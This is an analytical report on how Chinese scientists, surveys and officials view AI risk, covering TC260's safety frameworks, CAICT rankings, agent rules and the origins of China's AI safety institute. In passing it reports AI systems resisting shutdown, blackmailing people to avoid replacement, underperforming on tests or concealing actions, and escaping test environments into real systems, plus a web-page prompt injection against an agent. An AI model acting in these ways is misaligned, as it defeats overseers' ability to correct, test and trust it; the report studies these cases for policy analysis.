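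| Question | Chinese students, 2024 | American adults, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 35% |
| Support a six-month pause on large AI systems | 35% | 51% |
| Government should regulate AI | 85% | 70% |
| Little or no worry about AI's effects on daily life | 49% | 72% |
| AI will become more intelligent than people | 50% | 67% |

Corvino and Li concluded that Chinese students are less concerned about AI than people in the West, but the table only partly supports this. The students were more hopeful and less keen on a pause, but more of them had at least some everyday worry about AI. Americans in a Rethink Priorities survey also put AI last among causes of extinction. The two groups differ in age and education as well as nationality, and the students answered about a year later than most of the Americans.

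The answers to the extinction question are especially hard to compare. Corvino and Li say the question asked how worried students were, yet they report the answers as agreement or disagreement. They compare these answers with a YouGov poll in which 44% of Americans called such an outcome at least somewhat likely, but someone can think an event possible without worrying about it.

Translation adds more uncertainty. Corvino and Li replaced "transformative AI" with the Chinese for "frontier AI", because a literal translation wouldn't work. They also asked whether AI would develop "safely" without cooperation between China and the United States, and 61% of students thought it would not. The Chinese question presumably used *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", so some students may have had national security in mind.

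Students might also have been cautious about politics, since they gave their WeChat IDs to receive payment. Corvino and Li acknowledge that the answers on regulation and cooperation matched the government's preferences. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Survey* asked how many Chinese respondents would say that the government should regulate anything at all. According to the reply, none of the Chinese surveys consulted had asked this. Without that baseline, 85% support for regulating AI is hard to interpret.

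On the other hand, one of the researchers recalled in the comments on the LessWrong version of *Survey* that students seemed relaxed and rather amused to be asked. The students also chose surveillance as the most worrying risk, which people trying to please the authorities would be unlikely to choose. Political caution probably distorted answers to the extinction question least, because it had no obvious approved answer.

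### Zeng Yi's surveys

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has run two surveys in which Chinese respondents appear much more worried. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) analysed 1,032 questionnaires from the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. It defined "strong AI" as AI that matches or surpasses people in every respect. About 68% of respondents said strong AI would pose an existential risk, and 77% said people should develop it. Among the 63 respondents with honours from China's leading AI and computing bodies, the figures were 72% and 79%.

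The 68% in 2021 and the 17% among the students come from different questions and different kinds of samples, so the gap doesn't show that worry collapsed in three years. Zeng and Sun asked about a machine that by definition equals or exceeds people, whereas half the students weren't convinced that AI would ever be more intelligent than humans. Zeng's team published the questionnaire openly and shared it on WeChat, so people interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer. Only 29% of the team's respondents worked in AI, and they were less convinced of the existential risk than those in other fields.

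In this survey, 89% of respondents chose some date for the arrival of strong AI, early or late, and the most popular choice was 2050. Corvino and Li misread this total and write that around 90% expected strong AI only after 2120.

Zeng's second survey followed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Within a week, two centres he directs had collected 566 anonymous answers online. CLAI and CAIEG's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) reports that 27% supported the pause and another 6% wanted to pause all research on large models. About 31% were opposed, and 30% thought a pause wouldn't work.

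On a second question, 91% of respondents agreed that every large model used in social services should have to follow a framework for ethics, safety and governance. Even among people working on large models, 46% of whom opposed the pause, 81% agreed. But respondents weren't told what the framework would forbid or who would pay for it, so their answers don't show how many would delay a product for safety, let alone work on the problem themselves.

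### Researchers at international conferences

AI Impacts, an American research project, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of its 2016 survey, in which researchers estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those who had taken their first degrees in China gave this an even chance of happening within 28 years, compared with 76 years for those who had taken theirs in the United States.

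The difference is striking, but it rests on 36 people from China and 53 from the United States. The survey counted a Tsinghua graduate working in California as Chinese, but not an American professor in Beijing. Zeng and Sun concluded roughly the opposite, that Chinese scholars expected strong AI somewhat later than researchers abroad. Because the two studies used different definitions and very different samples, neither result establishes a national outlook.

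The 2023 edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), has better figures on extinction, though its headline results are worldwide. Of the researchers it reached, 2,778 (15%) responded. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%, while 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. AI researchers commonly combine hope with some fear of catastrophe, so the Chinese respondents who told Zeng that strong AI was both dangerous and worth building were not unusual.

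### Five scientists who have warned about AI

**Andrew Yao**, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has given the starkest warning. In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than people. He said that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated", whether through the nature of the machines or through malicious users (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). He proposed no detailed remedy in the speech, but he helps convene meetings where Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint warnings. He has since warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people.

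**Zeng Yi** told the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He said that people had given a superintelligence no practical reason to protect them, and that finding one might take decades. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) also records that he signed the pause letter. In 2023 he wrote that the main obstacle to coexistence came from humans rather than AI, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). In China, he sits on a national committee on AI governance and directs a Beijing institute that tests models.

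**Huang Tiejun**, who chairs BAAI, wrote in 2015 about a "superbrain" that could improve itself and surpass people. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than humanity, but admitted that it might be an angel or a devil. He has since distinguished sudden dangers, like the first atomic bomb, from slow ones, like pollution from fertiliser, and put low-quality machine-written text in the second group. Huang signed the pause letter in 2023. He has also said that investment in responding to risks should match the enthusiasm for development, though he doubts it will.

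**Zhou Bowen** of Shanghai AI Laboratory warns mainly that safety research is falling behind capability. He proposes the 45-degree rule and wants developers to "make safe AI" rather than make AI safe afterwards. He has presented these ideas at the Shanghai conference, where he also spoke at Concordia AI's forum in 2026. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, the programme's main model, SafeWork-R1, isn't obviously trained differently from other leading models.

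The longest-standing concern of **Zhang Bo**, a Tsinghua University professor and one of the founders of AI research in China, is the systems already in use. At an internet conference in Wuzhen in 2022, he said that people had expected to lose control of machines only when the machines approached human intelligence, but had lost it while they were still rudimentary. He wanted laws and public scrutiny to prevent deliberate misuse, and rigorous testing and supervision to prevent accidents. He dismissed AI-made weapons as a risk at the time and pointed to fraud using faked video. Zhang has since said that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and that governments should restrict such machines. He has a commercial interest in the subject as chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products.

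All five are eminent enough that officials listen to them, and the Carnegie Endowment found that momentum on AI safety in China first built among elite scientists like them. Their views don't show what thousands of less famous researchers believe. *US-China perspectives* describes the Chinese scholars who voice existential concerns as an influential minority, which seems about right.

A leader's concern about AI safety doesn't guarantee that their institution will do much research on it. Huang has led BAAI for years, but it has not been a major producer of safety research. Zhou's laboratory, by contrast, has produced a great deal.

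### The sceptics

Some Chinese scientists think the danger is remote because they think strong AI is a long way off, if it is possible at all. In Zeng's 2021 survey, they argued that machines cannot have consciousness or emotions, that computers built on mathematical logic cannot reproduce a human mind, and that science knows too little about intelligence to copy it. People in AI and the natural sciences were more likely than those in the humanities to say that strong AI would never arrive. In the 2023 survey, some respondents called large models overrated and worries about them meaningless. Others dismissed the pause letter as a show.

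CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* documents a narrower claim by other Chinese scientists, who doubt that these models will lead to general AI. Scientists with this doubt can still be seriously concerned about AI safety, because another method might succeed. Zeng himself works on brain-inspired AI.

Events have weakened the case that autonomous machines are far away. In 2021, about a fifth of Zeng's 63 distinguished respondents expected AI to reach at most the autonomy of a fruit fly by 2030, and only 5% expected it to reach the human level. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which took more autonomy than the lowest forecast allowed. The sceptics may still be right that a machine equal to people in every respect is distant, but Zhang's argument doesn't depend on one, because the date of strong AI matters less if people can lose control of crude systems.

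Executives' scepticism can be more practical. Eric Xu, for example, doubted that Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose such risks. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives second-hand evidence that such doubts are common. Interviewees who knew Chinese research circles reported widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI itself. One said that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money". Interviewees described similar doubts in Germany and Britain, so Silicon Valley may be the exception.

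It is harder to find a named scientist who believes that talk of AI risk serves foreign rivals. Labenz had only heard of people who believe this. Corvino and Li mention observers who see Western "doomerism" as a preoccupation of rich countries, or even an attempt to hold back poorer ones, but don't attribute this view to Chinese scientists.

The suspicion has some basis. The United States restricts China's access to computing power, so a Chinese engineer may reasonably ask who would gain if everyone slowed down. The answer might affect which remedies China could accept, but it wouldn't settle whether the warnings are true.

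English-language sources probably make scepticism look rarer than it is. MIRI, an American nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, set out to collect promising signals. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* deliberately chose three of the scientists who speak most about safety. Researchers who find the subject far-fetched also have little reason to give speeches about it.

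### What they say at home and abroad

Lao Mein suggested in 2023 that Chinese scientists mention AI risk because foreign publishers like to hear about it. If that were the main reason, their warnings should be rare in speeches and articles for Chinese audiences and have begun after the West took up the subject.

Several of these warnings don't fit the idea that Chinese scientists talk about AI risk to win foreign approval. Huang wrote about the superbrain in 2015, and Zhang warned about lost control in Wuzhen shortly before ChatGPT appeared. In 2020 Fang Binxing, an engineer best known for helping build China's internet censorship system, wrote that AI systems might harm people to defend their own "right to survive". He is unlikely to have been seeking foreign approval. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws mostly on Chinese-language sources. Many are speeches to entirely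 Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad, so they would have been a very poor way to influence foreigners.

Yao's speech is weaker evidence against Lao Mein's view. He gave it in Shanghai, but the conference was also a high-level meeting on global AI governance and attracted foreign guests. Zeng's remarks to the Security Council are weaker evidence still. MIRI cites them from Global Times, a state newspaper with an English edition. Their publication there shows that the authorities were happy to publicise them, but not that they wanted Chinese readers to take them seriously.

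Statements abroad concentrate on extinction and the need for countries to act together, while at home Zhang and Huang discuss extreme risks alongside fraud and poor-quality text. The usual remedies at home let development continue. Huang signed the pause letter, but said in a mid-2025 interview that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. He may have adjusted his message to the audience, or changed his mind in the two years after the letter.

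Western ideas can also shape what Chinese scientists tell one another. Zhou presented his 45-degree rule soon after METR published a similar graph of dangerous capabilities against protective measures. He may well have borrowed the graph, but if so, he probably did it because he believed the argument.

Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting the Communist Party, but have more freedom on questions its leaders haven't settled. In July 2024 the leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety, and since then warning about AI has also been politically safe in China. Warnings from before that date are therefore the best guide to what these scientists think.

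## AI safety ideas in official speeches, plans and standards

Chinese officials now use many of the same phrases as the scientists who warn about AI. Xi Jinping has spoken of preventing loss of control, and the national cybersecurity standards committee has described models that refuse to shut down. So far, the official texts that discuss loss of control in the most detail have had the least legal force.

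### "Always under human control"

In September 2021 an expert committee under the science ministry published its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which carried no penalties. The committee wanted people to be free to refuse an AI service, and to leave it or halt the system at any time. It also wanted AI to always remain under human control. Letting phone users turn off a recommendation feed would satisfy most of these provisions, so the committee may not have been thinking about superintelligence.

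China repeated the phrase about human control in the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal of October 2023. Premier Li Qiang argued at the 2025 World AI Conference that humanity should always control AI, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. Xi used the phrase at the same conference a year later. The phrase is easy for officials to repeat because it applies equally to a recommendation feed and a superintelligence, so its repetition is weak evidence of what they fear.

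At a July 2024 meeting known as the Third Plenum, the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted a long decision on reform, in which it promised to set up a system for supervising AI safety. The promise is one clause in the section on national security, next to a line on cybersecurity, and doesn't mention weapons or AI systems escaping human control. A Central Committee decision carries more political weight than any ministry's regulations, and the party gave officials until 2029 to complete the reforms. However, the decision only instructs officials and sets no rules for companies.

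Xi went further in April 2025, when he led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's two dozen or so most senior leaders. This too was an instruction to officials. In the official summary, he spoke of risks China had not met before and asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, points out in DigiChina's *Forum* that outsiders see only summaries of such sessions.

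The emergency guidelines that *AI Safety in China #23* covered later that year barely mentioned frontier risks, although "emergency response" sounds like preparation for a catastrophe. "Controllable" is also ambiguous. *AI Safety in China* took an official's repetition of the slogan in a spring 2025 essay as a sign of concern about loss of control, but Arcesati notes that "controllable" in Chinese AI policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In the last sense, a ministry could make its AI more controllable by replacing American chips with Chinese ones.

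### Three versions of TC260's framework

The most detailed official writing on runaway AI comes from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee. Under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, it released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) in September of that year and has revised it every September since. The framework had a diplomatic purpose from the start, because the committee said it wanted to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus among governments, companies and others.

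| Version | What TC260 wrote about losing control | Other frontier risks, new or expanded |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | Help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons |
| 2.0 (2025) | The same might follow a sudden leap in intelligence | Criminals turning open models into malicious ones |
| 3.0 (2026) | Some models have refused shutdown orders, hidden their abilities or broken out of test environments | AI that improves itself; agents that start cyberattacks unprompted |

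*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces the wording of the first two versions. In 2024, TC260 wrote only that it could not rule out a future AI that competes with people for control. In 2025, it added the sudden leap and a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, including AI "breaking loose".

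Version 2.0 was weaker on remedies. TC260 warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but in response it proposed only stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to another. The Carnegie Endowment found the proposal unsatisfying but considered the warning a significant development.

In 2026 TC260 began to report actual incidents. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) contains a box of cases attributed to industry reports. Some models rewrote or disabled a shutdown script after users told them to stop. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better assessment. Others broke out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to raise their scores. TC260 names no company, but the last case closely matches the attack by OpenAI's agents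 on Hugging Face in July. The committee concluded, as a Western alignment researcher would, that people may be unable to interrupt such systems or rely on tests of them.

In the preface, TC260 also says that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and asks whether people will be able to foresee and control its speed and direction. On the next page, it makes innovation the "first priority" and promises room for trial and error under supervision. TC260 wants to develop AI quickly and keep control of it, but doesn't say which should take priority if the two conflict.

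The third version also covers a lot that Western safety researchers would leave out. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, points to "cognitive warfare", damage to cultural diversity and illegal content that threatens ideological security. It also notes that TC260 lists foreign export controls as an inherent risk of AI, under the same broad heading as deceptive models. An appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty.

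The framework has less authority than readers might assume. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) told English readers that the Chinese government had issued version 3.0. The official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), credits TC260, working with research institutes and companies under the regulator's guidance. In a state television interview reprinted as 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained that the framework is guidance, not mandatory law. He compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, and thought companies would follow it to win users' trust. A company that ignores the framework breaks no rule, though its regulator may question it.

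Non-binding guidance suits the Cyberspace Administration, which was in no hurry to write more binding law after issuing its rules on generative AI. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator maintained its influence through TC260's annual updates. Guidance is also quicker to revise than law, which matters when models change as much in a year as they did between the second and third versions of the framework.

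### What Xi meant by "loss of control"

Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. In the official English version of the speech, *Full text* (2026), he asked for laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end he called on his audience to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", but he didn't define "loss of control".

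Arcesati believes this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular. At another Politburo session in January, he had warned about future technologies in general. On 8 July he told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes this as a change of tone, from treating AI as a technology that might go wrong to treating it as one that was going wrong.

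Officials quickly write Xi's words into their own documents, even though his speeches aren't law. TC260's third framework, published two months after his speech, repeats his list of laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency response in the same order, followed by the same words about human control. Those sentences show obedience to Xi rather than independent concern at TC260. The cases of deception and refused shutdown are better evidence of what worried the drafters, because Xi didn't mention anything like them.

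Xi may have meant AI systems that stop doing what people want. Arcesati thinks this is probably the best interpretation, though she finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment the way international safety researchers do.

He may also have meant control in a wider sense. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, suggested to Arcesati that the party was leaning towards a definition of human control that includes preserving people's judgement and power. By that definition, a hospital whose doctors approve whatever a diagnostic program recommends has lost some control, even if the program never makes a mistake.

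Others suspect that official warnings about loss of control refer to the state's control over society. The OhmyNews commentary contrasts an American fear that technology will escape human control with a Chinese fear that it will escape the order of state and society. The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), is broad enough to allow this reading. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established Chinese definition of the term for AI. It distinguished two general senses: a thing stops working according to its rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to steer and manage it. In the second sense, a censor might say that a chatbot spreading banned opinions is out of control, even if it does exactly what its users want.

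TC260 tends to use "loss of control" for runaway machines, often quite ordinary ones. In its principles, the committee applies the term to agents that misbehave, and in its passage on robots it warns that one machine out of control could set off a chain of failures in an automated warehouse or a fleet of vehicles. A Western reader who finds the term in an official translation may think of human extinction when the Chinese drafter was worried about a warehouse accident. TC260 also discusses escape from human control as a long-term danger, so readers have to judge from context which meaning is intended.

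The specialists in DigiChina's forum also noticed that Xi spoke of "inherent and secondary" risks. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group was struck by how prominently he placed them, because Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks. Arcesati thought the phrase might reflect concern about flaws in the design of models. But both terms are headings in TC260's framework, so Xi could have used them without knowing about alignment. The framework's inherent risks also include biased training data and cuts in the supply of foreign chips.

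### CAICT's ranking of the risks

In November 2025, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published a report that prioritised AI risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, CAICT rated loss of control over advanced, self-aware AI a "medium-low" priority. It considered this risk very severe but unlikely in the near term, and dependent on immature technology. It rated data leaks from chatbots in certain industries higher, at medium, because they were likely to happen, though less harmful.

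This method is biased towards present dangers. A risk that depends on immature technology is also unlikely to materialise soon, so the method counts nearly the same fact against it twice. The method also requires estimates of likelihood that are hard to make. CAICT, a think tank, acknowledged in its January 2026 report on AI safety governance that nobody can easily calculate the probability of events such as the use of AI for biological or chemical weapons. If the probability is unknown and the harm could be enormous, a low ranking needs more justification than a judgement that the risk is unlikely to materialise soon.

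CAICT's January report cites experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model got round a shutdown instruction in 7 of 100 trials, and tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail people who were about to replace it. The think tank recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control, but it thought other problems came first, as many Western officials would.

CAICT's testing programme has covered frontier risks inconsistently. According to ChinAI, CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, tested models for power-seeking and hostility to humanity, but the results published in May 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. CAICT restored frontier risks to the benchmark in February 2026.

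The official response to the craze for the agent program OpenClaw followed similar priorities. The industry ministry's vulnerability database published a warning on 5 February. In March, the national cybersecurity emergency team described how hidden instructions on a web page could make the program leak data. The Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" that month, a title based on the program's nickname. TC260 drafted a guide to installing, using and removing it. Officials acted within weeks because people were already running the program on their own computers. No comparable response followed the framework's warnings about self-replicating AI.

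### The working group under Zhou Bowen

On 20 March 2026, TC260 gave AI safety its own working group, WG9. A group for emerging technologies had previously handled it alongside subjects such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs the new group. AI Safety in China lists four vice-chairs, from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police ministry research institute and a state centre that evaluates IT security. The police institute's presence would make sense whether the group's main concern was crime or dissent.

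At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise one another's test results. His laboratory has its own tests for such risks, so he should know how to write a standard on them.

TC260's first list of work, from April, was more conventional. Its priorities for the year were grading the security of AI applications, assessing the maturity of companies' security, AI services that imitate people, agents, guardrails, and data protection. No item deals specifically with dangerous capabilities, although standards on agents or guardrails could cover them. A later 90-page TC260 report on agents, described in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, identified 11 threats. Most were practical problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, but the report also recommended limits on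 an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

WG9's more important task may be to plan which standards China will write. TC260 published its last such plan in January 2025, to implement the first framework, and by spring 2026 it hadn't updated the plan to match the second framework. If a risk appears only in the framework, companies have nothing specific to do about it. Once the committee writes a standard for that risk, engineers have a test to run and regulators can ask for the results. The new plan should show Zhou's influence better than his speeches do.

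### What the binding rules cover

CAICT describes Chinese AI regulation as a chain of algorithm registration, security assessments and enforcement campaigns. These measures mostly apply to services that companies offer to the public. Their most detailed requirements are the refusal tests for chatbots, and there are no comparable requirements for dangerous capabilities.

Recent rules and standards have mostly kept to this pattern. Rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026, including a ban on virtual partners for minors. Concordia's newsletter concluded that the rules allow human-like services in principle, subject to conditions. The revised Cybersecurity Law has a clause on AI, but the clause imposed no new legal duties. The first national standards on AI security, which AI Safety in China reviewed in 2025, dealt with current harms rather than frontier risks.

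Provincial governments might act before the national government does. Ng counted six that had issued policies on large models or artificial general intelligence by 2024, and noted that Beijing often tries policies locally before adopting them nationally. The provincial policies mainly aimed to promote development, but some included provisions on safety testing.

A general AI law could create duties for developers of powerful models. The government announced plans for one in 2023 but has since been vaguer about it. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council, China's cabinet, to have the power to suspend the development or deployment of AI that threatens human survival. A group at his institute has also proposed that developers of large models monitor for catastrophes caused by loss of control. These are scholars' proposals, and Zhou acknowledges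 that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs such a law. In August 2026 a senior foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into AI legislation, but a law could still be years away.

Rules on AI agents have come closest to addressing runaway systems. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines that name "operational loss of control" as a risk. The guidelines ask developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and they leave the final decision to the user. Reuters describes them as both guidelines and requirements, so it is unclear how strictly officials will enforce them.

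China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse of Concordia, quoted in The Standard's version of the Reuters report, said it would be the first in the world. Chinese law forbids companies to provide products or services that fail a mandatory standard, so this one could bind companies in a way that TC260's frameworks can't. If it requires only that agents protect passwords and ask permission before making payments, it would be useful but wouldn't address frontier risks.

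### What officials said in September 2026

Officials spoke about frontier risks unusually often in September 2026. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape from test environments, bypass safety limits and attack real systems. By then the warning applied to Chinese models as well as American ones, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute in August.

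The state security minister, Chen Yixin, raised a different concern on 13 September, writing that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could threaten China's critical infrastructure. A security official can take this threat very seriously without asking whether Chinese developers test their own models properly.

Officials who discussed the new framework acknowledged gaps in testing. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre under the regulator, said in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators make spot checks. The same system could be used to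 test for dangerous capabilities, but neither official mentioned such tests.

Chinese diplomats and state media responded with hostility when American AI leaders called for the industry to slow down. A China Daily editorial called the American proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. On 14 September, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering", according to CNA. The next day, he called for prompt safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and cited TC260's new framework, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). His two statements are compatible because Beijing accepts that AI could escape control but rejects a slowdown designed by American companies, especially while the United States restricts China's access to chips.

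### Concern, diplomacy or political control

MIRI's memo on promising signals from China treats many of these statements as evidence of real concern. Some of its best-known examples had foreign audiences, including Xi's speech in Shanghai, a vice-premier's speech at Davos and Xi's 2024 agreement with Joe Biden on AI and nuclear weapons. Leaders may well mean what they tell foreigners, but they also have other reasons to say it.

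One such reason, Lu suggests, is that Chinese models are now close to the best. While they lagged, officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Now China needs to show that it shares other countries' worries if it wants to lead on AI governance and win customers abroad. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. Xi's speech gives her some support, since he spent far more of it on openness, development and help for poorer countries than on loss of control.

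Diplomacy can also influence which risks officials mention. A government white paper on arms control in November 2025 described the dangers of combining AI with chemicals with both civilian and military uses, but its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber threats did not mention dangers from AI. A likely explanation, according to Concordia, is that China had recently co-hosted an international workshop on AI and chemical safety and may have wanted to advertise it.

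TC260 released its third framework in September, as it had the first two, and launched it at an annual cybersecurity event. This pattern weakens the case that it chose the date, shortly before Xi met Donald Trump, for diplomatic reasons. The complete English translation in the same file is more revealing, because it shows that TC260 wanted foreigners to read the document. The cases of deception are in the Chinese text as well, where Chinese companies and regulators would see them.

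Those cases don't rule out political control as a motive either. China relies on tests before launch to enforce its content rules. A model that recognised a test could refuse forbidden questions during it and then answer them for the public. A regulator concerned only with censorship would therefore still have good reason to worry about deceptive models.

Biological weapons would provide a clearer test of whether official concern is real, because a regulator interested only in controlling speech would gain little by measuring whether a model can help someone grow a virus. Concordia's newsletter reported on 10 September that China's AI regulator had flagged biological risks from AI alongside loss of control. If the regulator then required Chinese companies to test models for this ability before release, real concern would become by far the most plausible explanation. A delayed or cancelled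 release would be even stronger evidence, because a rule made as a diplomatic gesture might never be enforced.

Limits on open models would need careful interpretation because, as Arcesati points out, restrictions on access to Chinese models might reflect fear of losing valuable technology rather than concern about alignment. A government that wanted to protect trade secrets would stop foreigners from downloading a model but let Chinese companies keep using it, while one that thought the model dangerous would also limit who could have it in China.

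The evidence so far suggests that official concern is real but fairly narrow. Officials have seen agents break into outside systems, and they have responded with warnings, guidelines and work on a mandatory standard. They have done much less about weapons or machines that seek power, which appear in the frameworks but in none of the binding rules. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium expected Xi's speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. The mandatory standard on agents will be an early test of her prediction. If it requires developers to check whether an agent resists shutdown or behaves differently when tested, Chinese companies will for the first time have a legal duty to look for the behaviour that TC260 described in September.

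## How China came to have an AI safety institute

TC260 can specify what developers should test for, but someone else has to run the tests. Britain and the United States gave that job to new government bodies called AI safety institutes. CnAISDA describes itself as China's equivalent. Its history is documented well enough to trace how a Western idea changed as it went from an open letter in 2023 to a Chinese institution in 2025.

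Most of this history comes from a study that Singer and colleagues wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in June 2025. They conducted dozens of interviews and went through hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. Two of them, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, had already surveyed the likely candidates for a Chinese institute in autumn 2024, so they weren't reconstructing everything afterwards.

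The study covers public events well but is weaker on what the government wanted, and the authors qualify those claims with "likely" and "may". They give most of the credit to a small group of well-connected scholars, whom they call policy entrepreneurs. If some of those scholars were interviewed for the study, their role may be slightly overstated, because people who help build an institution tend to remember their own efforts best. The study also appeared four months after CnAISDA's launch, when there was little evidence of what the organisation would do.

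### From a one-sentence statement to Bletchley Park

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 prominent scientists and thinkers signed it, including Zeng Yi and other Chinese academics and business leaders. The statement proposed no specific action, so signing it committed them to little. But their names appeared alongside those of famous Western scientists, and Singer and colleagues think this made the subject more respectable in China.

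A more specific letter came that October from Chinese and Western scientists who had met near Oxford for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that Andrew Yao helps to convene. They called for countries to coordinate research and governance so that uncontrolled development would not endanger humanity. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's policy institute, signed two of the first three statements in the series. In May 2024 he and Yao, with other co-authors, warned in the journal *Science* that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous systems.

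Governments took up the subject in November 2023, when Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park. The British chose severe risks from the most capable models as the main topic and invited China despite fierce opposition. According to DigiChina, a vice-minister of science and technology led a Chinese delegation of academics. China signed the closing declaration with the United States, the European Union, Britain and 25 other countries. The signatories acknowledged that frontier models could do catastrophic harm and promised to support an "internationally inclusive" research network on frontier safety.

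China had already called for AI governance in its own Global AI Governance Initiative, published a few weeks before the Bletchley summit. The safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced at the summit were a new kind of institution. The British one had an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 staff, and planned to test, for example, whether a model made it easier for a novice to launch a cyberattack. According to Singer and colleagues, these announcements turned a general interest among Chinese experts into an effort to set up a counterpart.

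The people who had signed the statements were largely the people who later fronted the Chinese institute.

| Person | Activity abroad or with foreigners | Part in CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Convened the International Dialogues; co-wrote the *Science* article | Spoke at the launch; gave the opening remarks at its 2026 workshop |
| Xue Lan | Signed two statements from the Dialogues; co-wrote the *Science* article | Spoke at the launch, which his institute co-hosted |
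| Zeng Yi | Signed the extinction statement; advised on the *International AI Safety Report* | Appears among the leaders on its website |
| Fu Ying, former vice-minister of foreign affairs | Leads a Tsinghua centre that holds talks with American think tanks | Announced it in Paris and became its main public spokesperson |

The overlap is good evidence that the foreign meetings and the Chinese institute are connected. It doesn't show that these people got their concerns from the meetings, since several of them already had those concerns.

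### Rival bids in Beijing and Shanghai

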